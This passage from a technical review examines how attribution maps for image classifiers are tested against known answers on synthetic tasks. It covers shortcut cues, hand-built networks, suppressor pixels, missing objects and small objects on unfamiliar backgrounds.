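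If a network is 99% accurate, redrawing the background can change at most 2% of its answers. Domeniconi and colleagues also used different backgrounds for training and testing, so their networks could not have relied on memorised backgrounds.

The limit on how many answers the background can change rises quickly as accuracy falls. Lee and colleagues overlaid geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and trained networks on images in which every combination was equally common. About 95% of the attribution fell inside the shape for a convolutional network, compared with about 70% for an image transformer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer did worse because nothing in its design favours neighbouring pixels. But its accuracy averaged only 82%, so the background could change up to 36% of its answers. Some of the attribution outside the shape may therefore reflect real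 use of the background.

The limit also applies only to answers, whereas an attribution map explains the score behind an answer. Suppose a model multiplies the score used earlier for the size task, the amount by which the target exceeds the threshold, by 1 + u/100, where u is the area of an irrelevant object. The sign of the score never changes, so the model always answers correctly and its false-flip rate is zero. In the scene with areas of 30, 50, 80 (the target) and 120, enlarging the irrelevant object from 50 to 70 changes the score from −20.9 to −23.6. A faithful map would therefore give that object some attribution, but a benchmark that counts all such attribution as an error would penalise the map.

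### When one object is enough

The argument fails more seriously when several designated objects carry the same information. High accuracy then shows that the network uses at least one of them, but not which ones or how much it relies on each.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give a minimal counterexample. Their training set has two classes with one image each. One image shows a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other shows a round object in the centre and another near the bottom right edge. By design, both objects in each image indicate the class. A network trained on the two images classified both correctly. Zhang and colleagues then made two copies of each image, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network scored 100% on the edge objects and 50%, or chance, on the central ones.

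The test does not quite prove their conclusion that the network completely ignored the central objects. Suppose a network computes its score by adding +3 or −3 for the edge object, depending on the class, +1 or −1 for the central object, and a constant 2. It predicts the first class when the score is positive.

| Image shows | Score for first class | Score for second class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
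| both objects | 6 | −2 | 100% |
| edge object only | 5 | −1 | 100% |
| central object only | 3 | 1 | 50% |

This network would produce the same test results even though the central object has a third of the edge object's weight. Swapping the central objects between the two full images and measuring the change in score would show how much the network relies on them. The edge objects differ in position as well as shape, so the network may have learned only where they were. Still, the example shows that perfect accuracy does not imply that a network uses every designated object.

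Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found the same failure with 50,000 training images. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. Shah and colleagues then shuffled the photographs among the test images, so that they no longer matched the labels. This changed neither the networks' accuracy nor the distribution of their scores. Shuffling the digits instead reduced accuracy to chance. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs were informative enough to use.

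In another of their experiments, which used lists of numbers instead of images, one simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and several more complex features predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on all the features relied only on the simple one and reached about 95% accuracy. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100%. The target's area could play a similar role to the simple feature in the size task, since it predicts the label fairly well without any comparison to other objects.

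The smallest object is even easier to neglect. If the areas are again independent and the two labels equally common, with k fixed at 0.29, a model that makes the best possible use of the target and the largest object but ignores the smallest would score about 96% in five-object scenes and 99% in nine-object scenes. Even 99% accuracy would therefore not show that a classifier uses all three designated objects.

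Which feature a network learns can also depend on the amount of training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as choosing the solution with the lowest total cost:

cost = L + N·D

Here L is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the solution predicts imperfectly. A more complex solution gives a smaller total once N exceeds the extra bits needed to describe it divided by the bits it saves per example. As an illustration, if comparing sizes took 2,000 more bits to describe than a cut-off on the target's area but saved 0.2 bits per image, the switch would come at 10,000 images. If two features predict the label equally well, the saving is zero and extra data never favours the more complex one, which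 fits the result with digits and photographs.

Marty and colleagues tested this theory on coloured handwritten digits and found that networks changed features in the order the theory predicts. In their account, a large training set can also make it worthwhile to learn a complex but unreliable cue, so more data is not always better. In the size task, a network trained on a few thousand scenes may therefore use different objects from one trained on 16,000.

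Networks trained on the same images can differ too, a phenomenon called the Rashomon effect. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks for each setting. Some settings varied only the starting weights, and others only the order of the training data or the random switching-off of units during training. Equally accurate networks could predict the same class for an input but have different attribution maps. This suggests that they used different features, although Apicella and colleagues caution that the maps do not support causal claims about how a network works. Finding out whether the networks really differ would require changing the inputs and comparing the responses.

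### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues address this by designing the network as well as the data. In their main task, each image contains patches of different colours on a plain background, and the network has to identify the colour that covers the most pixels. They set every weight by hand so that the network detects each colour and counts its pixels. All the coloured pixels then affect the output equally.

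The colour detector uses the ReLU function, a standard network component that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For whole numbers, the following expression is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise:

I₍>i₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

To detect the value 5, the network subtracts the result for "greater than 5" from the result for "greater than 4". The difference is 1 when the value is 5 and 0 for any other whole number. Three such detectors, for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, identify a colour. Later layers count the matching pixels. The full network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as a small conventional image network.

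With such a network, errors in the map must come from the attribution method. Zhang and colleagues gave each method a single score, with a pass mark of 0.5, that combined how much of its attribution fell on the right pixels with how fully it covered them. Occlusion passed when it replaced pixels with the dark grey of the background, but failed when it used black. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, also passed only with the correct grey. LIME, which hides groups of pixels and fits a simple model to the resulting scores, passed or failed depending on how the software grouped the pixels. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the right pixels but often mixed up those that supported the answer with those that counted against it.

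Another version of the network shows why interventions need realistic images. Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond to any unplanned colour and disrupt the pixel count, imitating a trained network's erratic response to unfamiliar input. They then tried several common checks that alter pixels and observe the output, including insertion, which reveals the pixels with the highest attribution first and tracks the score. Insertion's ranking of attribution methods had a correlation of 0.42 with the true ranking in the ordinary network, but only 0.02 in the erratic one. Resizing an object within the range of areas used in training avoids this problem, but covering it with a grey square may not.

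Lee and colleagues also cite the Rashomon effect as their reason for building networks by hand in *XAI-Units*. These networks work on tables of numbers, and each isolates one type of behaviour. In one, some inputs cancel the effect of others, much as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. They trained the networks for their image data in the usual way, so the results for shapes on textured backgrounds lack the guarantee that comes from building a network by hand.

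A test on one of the hand-built networks revealed a software fault. Some of the network's inputs could not affect its output, so a correct attribution method should have had an error of 0. A popular software library's version of DeepLIFT, which compares each input with a reference value, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to 0. On a trained network for the same task, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a test on that network alone would have missed the fault.

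### Do hand-built networks resemble trained ones?

A method's performance on a hand-built network may not carry over to trained ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained network, and some of Lee and colleagues' results support this concern. In the task with cancelling inputs, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on a trained one. A method that samples Shapley values was much more accurate than integrated gradients on the hand-built network, with an error of 0.055, but slightly less accurate on the trained one, with an error of 0.068.

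Lee and colleagues suspect that the cancellation pushes gradients to zero in the hand-built network, while a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units. The comparison is not entirely fair because the trained networks had not learned the task perfectly, so the answer key used to score their maps may not describe what those networks do.

Research on language-model components has faced the same difficulty. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The paper describes tests on such models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) notes that most of the weights and activations in these transformers are zero, unlike those in trained ones.

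As a compromise, Gupta and colleagues train a network to follow a known algorithm. During training, they run the network on two inputs and copy an internal value from one run into the other. They train the network's output to match what the algorithm would give after the same change. They also copy values in parts of the network that have no role in the algorithm, and penalise any change in the output. The resulting transformers had more natural weights than the compiled ones, and disabling parts of them changed their accuracy in a way more like that of ordinarily trained transformers.

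A similar method could work for the size task, although Gupta and colleagues studied neither images nor attribution maps. One internal value would represent the largest object's area and another the smallest's. In the scene with areas of 30, 50, 80 and 120, replacing the value for 120 with the value for 90 from another scene should change the answer from small to big. A network that passed many such tests would have both a known mechanism and trained weights.

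As Zhang and colleagues point out, a single failure on a hand-built network disproves the claim that a method works on every network of that type, but a pass does not prove the claim. A failure also does not show that the method will fail on a particular trained classifier. Testing that still requires measuring what the classifier uses.

### Training the map to fall on the object

Dembinsky and colleagues made such measurements while studying whether training a network to produce better-placed maps also makes it rely less on a cue. Their images showed garments from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures in ten classes, at random positions on photographs from CIFAR-10. The cue was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a colour cast over the whole image. It matched the garment's class with probability p = 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. Each version had 20,000 training images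 and two test sets of 5,000, one with the same p as in training and one with random cues.

They also tested each network on images with only the garment and images with only the cue. A network that used only the cue would score 100% on the cue images and about 10% (chance) on the garment images. With the corner square, a standard convolutional network did better on the cue images at every p, even 0.5. With backgrounds and colour casts, it did better on the garment images at the lowest p and on the cue images at the highest. The test somewhat favours the cue, because a coloured square is easier to recognise than a garment, but it shows directly that the network had learned the cue, while a map gives only indirect evidence.

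Dembinsky and colleagues then tried four additions to training. The first penalised attribution outside the garment, and the second rewarded attribution maps that matched the garment's outline and interior. The third trained the network to classify images with everything but the garment removed, and the fourth trained it to be unsure about images in which the garment was hidden.

As noted earlier, the additions that acted on the map raised attribution share by up to 14 points but accuracy with random cues by at most 1.6. Even that small gain in accuracy may be overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues used the same measure to choose the strength of each addition. Training on the garment alone improved accuracy more and shifted the network most reliably from the cue to the garment. It worked best for corner squares and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. The gains were weaker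 for colour casts, which cover the whole image and are therefore harder to separate from the garment.

The type of map matters for interpreting the 14 points. Dembinsky and colleagues trained with gradient maps, and the gains were clearest for these maps and closely related methods. The gains were weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. This suggests that training changed the gradients more than it changed the network's dependence on the garment.

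In one case, with a corner square at p = 0.95, combining all four additions improved nearly every measure. Accuracy rose with random cues and on garments alone, accuracy on cues alone fell, and the network's maps moved towards the garment. But the maps became less faithful on a test that compares the effect of altering the pixels with the highest attribution with that of altering those with the lowest. Dembinsky and colleagues infer that the maps had moved further towards the garment than the network's behaviour had.

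Better-placed maps were therefore weak evidence of less reliance on the cue, although the two sometimes occurred together. Dembinsky and colleagues do not reject this kind of training altogether, but they compare the problem to Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less informative once it is a target. The same problem would arise if someone trained a size classifier to highlight the target, largest and smallest objects and then cited its maps as evidence that it used those objects.

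### Intervening first, then judging the map

These results support measuring what a network uses before scoring its maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, describes such a protocol, which Bastings and colleagues proposed for text classifiers. The researcher plants known words as shortcuts, verifies that the trained model uses them, and then checks whether the attribution method ranks those words near the top.

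Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, use the model's own responses as the answer key. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds with removable parts such as beaks and wings. The importance of part j is the drop in the model's score f when the program removes that part from image x:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

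This answer key describes the model rather than the labeling rule, regardless of the model's accuracy. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part produces a kind of image the model was trained on.

Removing one part at a time can still mislead. If either of two objects is enough for the answer, removing just one may barely change the score, so both will seem unimportant. Researchers should also change such objects together or make them point to different answers. Removing the largest or smallest object in the size task causes another problem, because a different object then becomes the largest or smallest.

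Resizing is a better intervention for that task. A researcher could resize the target, the largest object, the smallest object and an irrelevant object in turn, changing each by the same number of pixels and staying within the range of areas used in training. Recording the score as well as the answer would reveal effects too small to change the predicted label. The researcher should repeat the test on several networks trained from different starting weights, then compare each network's attribution maps with its measured responses. The possible outcomes for the largest object are given below, with attribution judged against what the measured response would predict for the method.

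| Resizing the largest object | Attribution on it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| changes the score as the rule predicts | substantial | the network uses the object and the map shows it |
| changes the score as the rule predicts | little or none | the map misses an object that the network uses |
| has no effect | substantial | the map is plausible but not faithful |
| has no effect | little or none | the map is faithful, but the network has not learned the rule |

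If a network does not use the largest object, scoring its maps against the label rule alone would give a higher score to a map that wrongly highlights that object than to one that correctly leaves it out.

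## Where attribution methods go wrong when the right answer is known

Synthetic tasks have exposed several kinds of error in attribution maps, and a method that passes one test often fails another. Much of the evidence dates from 2019 to 2022, but studies from 2026 still find maps that highlight uninformative pixels and maps that miss part of what a network uses.

### Pixels that carry no class information

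Suppose an image has only two pixels. The brightness of the left pixel is the room's lighting plus 1 for class A, or minus 1 for class B. The brightness of the right pixel is just the lighting. If the lighting is 3, the two pixels are 4 and 3 for class A, and 2 and 3 for class B. The right pixel alone can't be used to tell the classes apart, but subtracting it from the left pixel always gives 1 for class A and −1 for class B. A classifier that does this subtraction has a gradient of 1 on the left pixel and −1 on the right, so a gradient map gives half the attribution to a pixel that has no relation to the class.

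Statisticians call the right pixel a suppressor variable, because it helps a model only by cancelling noise in another variable. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the noise in the two pixels has a correlation of 0.8. The best classifier weights the left and right pixels in the ratio 1 to −0.8. With a noise variance of 1 in each pixel, it classifies 95% of images correctly, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses only the left pixel.

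Clark and colleagues count attribution to a suppressor as an error, because people tend to take it to mean that the pixel is related to the class. But the classifier uses that pixel, so the map is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. The better view depends on the map's purpose. A doctor looking for signs of a disease wants to see pixels related to the disease, while an engineer checking a network wants to see the pixels it uses.

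The engineer's view makes more sense for the size task. A designer could balance the scenes so that, for every size of the largest object, half the targets are big. The largest object's size would then be a suppressor, because you couldn't predict the label from it alone, but you would still need it to apply the rule.

Clark and colleagues tested whether removing correlations between pixels improves attribution maps. They used XAI-TRIS, a 2024 benchmark with four tasks of 10,000 images each. The images are 8 by 8 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped tetrominoes (figures made of four blocks, as in Tetris) over random noise. The noise is either independent from pixel to pixel or smoothed. When it is smoothed, a network can use pixels outside the figure to estimate the noise inside it.

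One study tested 16 attribution methods on three types of network. Precision, the share of the figure's pixels among the highest-ranked ones, tended to be lower with smoothed noise. Some of the attribution outside the figures may have been correct, since the networks only had to reach 80% accuracy and may have relied on chance patterns in the background.

Whitening transforms the pixel values to remove the correlations between them. Clark and colleagues tried five whitening techniques. Three brought the average scores nearly back to the level for independent noise, but the gains varied between attribution methods and networks. In the two-pixel case, only partial regression removed the weight on the right pixel, and it was one of the two least effective techniques on the images. Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening gives no fundamental protection against attribution to suppressors.

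Partial regression succeeds in the two-pixel case only by moving the subtraction from the classifier to the preprocessing. It replaces each pixel with the part that the other pixel cannot predict, so the new left pixel is already the old left pixel minus 0.8 times the right one. The original right pixel still affects the answer, but the map no longer shows it. Whitening also requires training a new network on the transformed images, so it cannot correct the maps of an existing one.

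### Small shapes over Where's Waldo backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues designed their dataset of geometric figures partly to challenge coarse class activation maps. The backgrounds are crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, and the figures can be smaller than one cell of the maps' usual 7 by 7 grid. In an early layer with a 56 by 56 grid, a figure 16 pixels wide would cover 16 cells, but maps from early layers are noisy because these layers respond to edges and textures of all kinds.

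The proposed remedy, RefineCAM, multiplies the map from an early layer by the maps from later layers, pixel by pixel. A pixel keeps a high score only if it scores high in every map. This removes noise, but it cannot restore anything missing from any one map. In the size task, if the smallest object were missing from the coarse map from the last layer, it would be missing from the refined map too.

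Domeniconi and colleagues used the figures mainly to find a good way of scoring maps on photographs, which have no masks marking the correct pixels. A meaningless map can easily do well on some popular scores. Average Drop, for example, multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the network's confidence falls. A map with a value of 0.5 at all but two pixels does little more than dim the image, so it scored about as well as genuine maps.

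A proposed score, ARCC, had the highest correlation with how well the maps matched the figures. One component compares the effect of removing the highest-ranked pixels with that of removing the lowest-ranked ones. Another rewards stable maps, and a third rewards maps that highlight little of the image. The third suits a task with one small figure, but in the size task it could favour a map of the target alone over one that also marks the largest and smallest objects.

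On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, RefineCAM raised the average ARCC score in 13 of 20 combinations of method and network, but on the one image transformer it lowered the score for four of the five methods. The test compared refined maps with unrefined maps from the early layer, so it does not show that RefineCAM improves on the usual maps from the last layer. The photographs had no masks, so the test also does not show how well the refined maps fit small objects.

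### Answers that depend on several objects

The tetromino and Waldo tasks mostly have one figure to find. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) tests cases where the answer depends on more than one object. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses black images 64 pixels wide with up to three white objects: a letter A or B, a box 10 pixels wide and a box 4 pixels wide.

In two of its seven tasks, the label depends on one object, such as whether the large box is present. In the other five, it depends on more than one. For example, the letter may determine the label when the small box is present, and the presence of the large box may determine it otherwise. Kim and colleagues tested each network separately on every combination of objects that the task allowed. If a network is almost always right on images that differ in only one object, it is probably following the rule.

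They then measured how much attribution fell on relevant and irrelevant objects, and counted a map as successful if more than half fell on the relevant ones. In the one-object tasks, most methods succeeded on average, but plain gradients failed, as did SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Adding irrelevant objects drew attribution away from the relevant one, although the rule had not changed.

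In the tasks that combined objects, the average share of attribution on relevant objects fell for every method, and the best methods barely reached half. The share also fell in larger networks. Integrated gradients highlighted essentially every object in the sample images for all the tasks, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst-case share was far below half for every method, even in the one-object tasks.

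The difference in object size may explain some of these failures, because the large box covers 100 pixels and the small one 16, and Kim and colleagues did not correct for this. But it cannot explain why the maps looked alike across tasks, because the objects were the same sizes in every task. *AttributionLab* later found failures on networks whose weights were set by hand, so the mechanism was known for certain.

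### Unsuspected cues and false alarms

People often make attribution maps to discover shortcuts that nobody has thought of. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this use on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

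To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network faulty if this moved more than 85% of the images into the cue's class, and sound if none of the cues moved more than 10%. They then compared maps using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. Their three measures were:

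- **Known cue:** the similarity between a faulty network's map of an image with the cue and an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the similarity between the maps of a faulty and a sound network for an image without the cue. A high value means that the map gives no warning.
- **False alarm:** the similarity between the maps of a sound and a faulty network for an image with the cue. A high value means that the sound network looks faulty.

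The table gives the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

| Method | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

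Guided backpropagation was best at marking the tag when the network relied on it, but its maps looked much the same when the network did not. All four methods gave some attribution to the tag even in networks that did not rely on it. None reliably showed when a network relied on the blurred background, which has no distinct shape for a map to mark.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag when the user sees only images without it. Their cause-for-concern scores support this less clearly than the paper suggests. On their scale, values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the faulty and sound networks' maps did differ for three of the methods. However, a user normally has only one network, without a sound copy to compare it with. Even with a copy, a difference between the maps would not identify a tag that appears in neither image.

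They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a faulty classifier, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps. The SmoothGrad median was still 3 when the experimenters told people about possible cues in advance. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median was below 3 only among people who knew about the possible cues and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures reliance on a concept chosen in advance.

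### Two classifiers trained on the same images

An attribution method may highlight a sharp-edged tag whatever the network has learned. One way to separate the effect of the image from that of the network is to train two networks on the same images with different labels. Yang and Kim (2019) did this in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. To build their benchmark, BAM, they pasted 10 kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto 10 kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each combination. One network learned to name the object and the other to name the scene.

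| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted on a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Chance is 10%, so each classifier needed only its own part of the image. A good attribution method should give the pasted object more attribution for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. Both classifiers receive identical pixels, so the object's size, position and edges cannot explain a difference. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the heat-map methods.

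In another test, Yang and Kim pasted dogs into every training image of 1 to 10 scene classes. A dog helps identify a bamboo forest if few other scenes contain dogs, but not if they all do. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 points when up to six classes had dogs, and by at most 2 points when seven or more did. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog followed this pattern closely, while guided backpropagation showed the dog's outline even when removing the dog had little effect.

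Plain gradients did well on another of Yang and Kim's BAM measures, which checked whether a pasted object got less attribution from the scene classifier than the scenery it covered. But they failed even the simple SMERF tasks. A noisy map can give an object less attribution when the object matters less, as BAM requires, without putting half its attribution on the right object, as SMERF requires. Grad-CAM also had an advantage in BAM because the pasted objects were a third to half the size of the scene, so its coarse grid mattered little.

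The same design would work for MALeViC scenes. One network could classify whether the red target is big, and another whether it is a square. The largest object matters only to the first question, so an attribution method should give it more attribution for the size classifier than for the shape classifier. Researchers would first have to resize that object to confirm that the size classifier uses it and the shape classifier does not.

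### Comparisons that a heat map cannot show

A heat map gives each pixel one number, so it can mark the target, the largest and the smallest object, but it cannot show that the classifier compared their sizes. A classifier that checked whether the same three objects had the same colour could produce the same map. Counting raises a similar problem. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) introduces a dataset in which the class depends on whether the number of triangles is even or odd. Every triangle matters, but marking them all does not explain why the answer is "even".

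Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position*, argue that explanations should show how objects relate to each other as well as where they are. In their example, two images contain the same two triangles at different angles and belong to different classes. A map would highlight both triangles in each image, so the explanations would be the same even though the classes differ. They also point out that a silver hoop in a photograph could be a ring or a bracelet, and only another object of known size can show which it is.

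To illustrate the problem, Tomaszewska and Biecek applied five attribution methods to networks that estimated the distance to the nearest vehicle in street photographs. In one picture, where the correct answer was 8 to 20 metres, LIME highlighted the nearest vehicle. They point out that a network that distinguished cars from planes might give the same map. They show only a few pictures and do not establish whether the networks used the vehicle's apparent size, its position on the road or something else. But their main argument does not depend on these examples, because it follows from what a heat map records.

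An attribution map can show that a network used an animal's ear, but not whether it used the ear's pointed tip or its broad base. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) found that this limitation matters to people who use the maps. The more alike the distinguishing features of two classes looked, the less useful the maps were, and they did not help at all on a task with ImageNet photographs.

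One possible improvement is to score pairs of inputs as well as single ones. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* reports that such scores helped to distinguish logical relations in simple datasets built from logical formulas. If v is the model's score when only certain objects are visible, the interaction between objects i and j, with the others hidden, is:

I(i, j) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

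The objects in the earlier scene have areas of 30, 50, 80 (the target) and 120. The target stays visible throughout, and v is the amount by which it exceeds the threshold. When the target is alone, v is 0. Adding only the 30 raises v to 14.5, and adding only the 50 raises it to 8.7. Adding both gives 14.5, because the 30 is then the smallest object and the 50 has no effect. Their interaction is 14.5 − 14.5 − 8.7 + 0 = −8.7.

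The negative value shows that the two objects compete to be the smallest. It also explains the irrelevant object's earlier Shapley value of 4.35, which is half of 8.7. The interaction between the 30 and the 120 is 0 because their effects on the threshold add up. The pair scores show more about how the objects' effects combine, but they don't show that the model uses the objects' areas. Resizing an object and then recolouring it would show that directly.

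*CREG* extracts directional relations between two objects by combining a map with the objects' known boxes, and tests this on 836 examples from three photograph collections. The boxes supply information that the map lacks. A synthetic scene could likewise supply each object's area, but a researcher would still have to show that the model used the areas.

### Objects that are missing

The right answer can also depend partly on the absence of an object, and the image has no pixels where an attribution map could mark that absence. In a scene with objects of area 30, 50, 60 and 80, where the target is the object of area 80, the threshold is 65.5 and the target is big. Adding an object of area 120 would raise the threshold to 93.9 and make the target small.

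In 2025, Adjavon, Eckstein and Funke released *Discriminative Attribution Dataset B*, a dataset for testing this problem. Each image contains two of three shapes (circles, squares and triangles), and the class depends on which shape is missing. Eckstein and Funke had already used this design with other colleagues in 2021. They trained an image generator to turn an image of one class into a similar image of another class. Then they took the pixels that an attribution map highlighted, copied them from the original image into the new one, and measured how far this restored the classifier's original answer. A map scored higher if it took fewer pixels to restore the answer.

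Integrated gradients scored 0.48, the same as a random map, and Grad-CAM scored 0.80. Versions of the methods that compared the original with the generated image scored between 0.88 and 0.95. But a pixel-by-pixel difference between the two images, which does not involve the classifier, scored 0.91. A method may therefore score high just by showing where the two images differ.

A network can also classify the images in this dataset without relying on an absence. Since two shapes are always present, a network that detects triangles and squares can infer that circles are missing. If it does so, a map that highlights the triangles and squares is correct. To check whether the network uses this shortcut, a researcher could add a circle and see whether the score for "no circles" falls, although an image with all three shapes would be unlike the training images.

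*Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) included a class defined by the absence of a pattern at a particular place, and none of the methods it tested fully explained this class. The paper's partial explanation is that many methods pass no attribution back through a ReLU unit that outputs zero. SMERF avoids the issue by leaving absences out of its answer key. In its task where label 1 requires both boxes, an image with one box gets label 0 because the other is missing, but the key lists no relevant object.

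Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, offer a partial solution. They trained a small network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. Pixels of other colours raised the network's output for "no green pixel", and green pixels lowered it. On an image without green, integrated gradients highlighted only the other colours. On an image with a green pixel, the map for the same output gave that pixel a negative score. They therefore compute maps for each class's output on images of other classes as well as its own.

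Hesse and colleagues also showed that ignoring absent features can leave a shortcut in place. They added coloured patches to all the images of benign skin lesions in a training set and to none of the malignant ones. A common correction penalises attribution to the patch in the map for "benign". They also penalised it in the map for "malignant", because a network can use the lack of a patch as evidence of malignancy. The table gives the average accuracy over the two classes.

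| Correction during training | Patches on benign lesions | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Map for "benign" | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Maps for both classes | 89% | 81% | 59% |

The last column shows that some of the bias remained after both corrections, as the network still recognised only 43% of malignant lesions that had a patch, up from 17% with the common correction. Hesse and colleagues nevertheless believe they removed the bias, and take as evidence that a network trained without any patches also reached 81% on images without patches.

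### Maps as a first screen

Attribution maps can still help researchers decide what to test. A gradient map takes one backward pass, while resizing and recolouring every object in a nine-object scene takes 18 edited images. If a map of a size classifier assigns a large share of the attribution to a mid-sized blue object, the researcher can start by repainting that object and checking whether the score changes.

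Adebayo and colleagues recommend a similar use. To confirm that a network relies on a visible cue, they advise computing maps on images that contain the suspected cue, for the class associated with it. Even a clear highlight needs a follow-up test, because they also found false alarms. A map with no suspicious highlights doesn't rule out reliance on a cue, because the cue may be absent from the chosen images or spread across the background.

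Yang and Kim propose BAM as an inexpensive way to screen attribution methods before studies with human users, because a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Grad-CAM did well in BAM with one large object per image, so a check for size classifiers should include small objects and scenes where the answer depends on several objects.

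## Realistic images and vision-language models

When researchers generate images of coloured shapes with a program, they have an exact rule for the labels, know which pixels each object covers, and can redraw one object without changing the others. They lose all three advantages with photographs. Labelling by size requires a definite list of objects and their sizes, but a distant bus can cover fewer pixels than a nearby bicycle, and it is unclear whether windows and lamp posts should be included. Most researchers who use photographs therefore ask the simpler question of whether a model can recognise an object without help from its surroundings.

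Even that question is hard to test cleanly. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tried to cut objects out of photographs with Segment Anything, a widely used program for outlining objects. Its outlines of small, thin objects such as insects were too inaccurate, so they used rectangular boxes drawn by people, which include some of the original background. Removing an object also requires making up the background behind it. Rendered scenes, such as the traffic signs of Sielemann and colleagues, avoid these problems but look less like photographs.

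### Small objects on unfamiliar backgrounds

Fatima and colleagues built the Hard-Spurious-ImageNet dataset from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They cut out each object, filled the hole with an image-editing model, and pasted the object onto either its own filled-in background or one from a random photograph. They placed it in the centre or the top right corner, at a size of 56, 84 or 112 pixels. The images are 224 pixels wide, so these sizes cover 6%, 14% and 25% of the image. In ordinary ImageNet photographs, the object fills about half.

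The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, the best of the five networks in the main comparison, which scores 85.9% on the original photographs.

| Object width | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| 84 pixels | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 56 pixels | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

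For centred objects, a random background lowered the score by 12 points at the largest size and 39 at the smallest. Moving the object to the corner lowered it by only 3 to 10 points. The other four networks scored between 1% and 7% on the smallest objects in the corner of a random background.

Part of the fall occurs because a shrunken object loses detail, whatever its background. But this cannot explain why the gap between own and random backgrounds widens, since both versions contain the same small object. The gap may arise because the object's own background helps the network or because the random one misleads it, two effects that a set of images with plain backgrounds would have distinguished but this experiment does not.

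Existing remedies added little to ordinary training. Fatima and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network further on their images, 80% of which came from easier combinations of size, position and background. Ordinary training raised accuracy on the hardest combinations from 16.5% to 57.6%. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data, which worked on Waterbirds but not on Spurious Vehicles, reached 59.8%. Just Train Twice, which repeats training with extra copies of the images that a first model got wrong, reached 46.5%.

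Better training data helped more. When every combination was equally common in ordinary training, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 8 points for the smallest centred objects, compared with 34 for the original network. By contrast, a standard recipe of random image alterations raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76% to 80%, but lowered it for objects of all three sizes in the corner of a random background.

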